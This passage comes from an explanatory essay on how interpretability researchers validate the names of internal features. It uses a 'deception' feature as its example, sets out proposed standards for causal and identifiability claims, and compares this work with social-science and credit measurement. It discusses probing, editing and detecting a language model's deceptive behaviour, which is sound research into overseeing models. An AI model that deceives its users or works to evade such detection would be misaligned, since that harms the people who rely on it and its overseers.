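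Their remedy resembles the checks on a teacher's score. It includes testing the measure on documents that experts agree should score high or low. Researchers could also have a language model rewrite a paper without its claims to novelty, then subtract the rewritten version's score from the original's. This should remove the effect of the topic, as long as the rewriting changes nothing else.

Some researchers already compare their measurements with outside evidence. In 2018 Nikhil Garg and colleagues measured gender stereotypes in embeddings of American English and compared them with census figures on the share of women in each occupation. The two were related. This is useful evidence, but the embedding measure could reflect only who held each job rather than what people thought of them.

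### New standards for claims about features

Several proposals from 2026 would require researchers to state their claims more exactly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish three kinds of question: whether a feature goes along with a behaviour, whether changing the feature changes the behaviour, and what would have happened on one particular input if the feature had been different. They argue that researchers often have evidence about the first but write as if they had answered the others. For example, a good description of a sparse autoencoder's feature shows only when the feature fires. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) has a finer scale of six kinds of claim, from some trace of a concept in the activations to an account that correctly predicts the results of new experiments.

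Applied to the deception feature, the proposals come to roughly this:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain information about deception | A probe works on new passages | Whether the model uses the information |
| This feature responds to deception | It has high precision and recall, and is silent on honest reports about fraud | Whether it affects what the model does |
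| Strengthening it makes the model deceive more | A controlled edit has that effect | Whether the model normally deceives this way |
| The model deceives by means of this feature | The account correctly predicts new edits in new settings | Whether the definition of deception was a good one |

Joshi and colleagues also ask for *identifiability*, which means that the evidence must rule out rival answers. The activation (3, 4) fails this requirement because one feature explains it as well as two. The clinic example fails too, because poor records and healthier patients predicted the same averages. More evidence of the same kind would not help in either case. The researchers compare this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them would not distinguish them, but a magnet would.

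Hu and colleagues, citing Bridgman on measurement, argue that what researchers find in a network depends partly on the method they use, so the choice of method is part of the evidence. They also recommend treating the feature itself as a hypothesis, because the model may compute with single neurons or with large groups of features that no single name fits. Barez and colleagues similarly advise presenting an autoencoder's features as one workable way of dividing up the activations, not as the true one.

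None of these proposals specifies what a word such as "deception" should mean. A researcher could meet the requirements in the first three rows of the table using labels from people who counted every false statement as deceptive. The feature would then be a well-tested detector of false statements, wrongly named "deception".

### Experiments that no lender could run

Despite these faults, a network is much easier to experiment on than a society. A researcher can run the same model on the same passage twice, changing only one feature, and repeat this on a million passages. Nobody can rerun a woman's last two years without one of her house moves to see whether she still misses a payment. Gerasimov and colleagues could repeat their whole measurement 96 times with only the seed changed, while a hospital can't treat the same patients again with different doctors. Most of the faults in this section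 came to light because researchers could run such experiments easily. Researchers may therefore end up with better evidence for the names of internal features than for those of most columns in a credit file.

This is a strong reason for optimism about learning what a feature does inside a model, but it helps less with what the feature indicates about people. Suppose a bank's language model reads applicants' letters, and researchers find one feature for evictions and another for escaping a violent home. The letters give reasons for moving that the count of address changes leaves out, so the model could treat the two kinds of move differently. Experiments on the network could show that the second feature fires on the right letters and that strengthening it lowers the applicant's score. But to find out whether people who escape a violent home are more likely to default, the bank would have to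 track whether they repay their loans.
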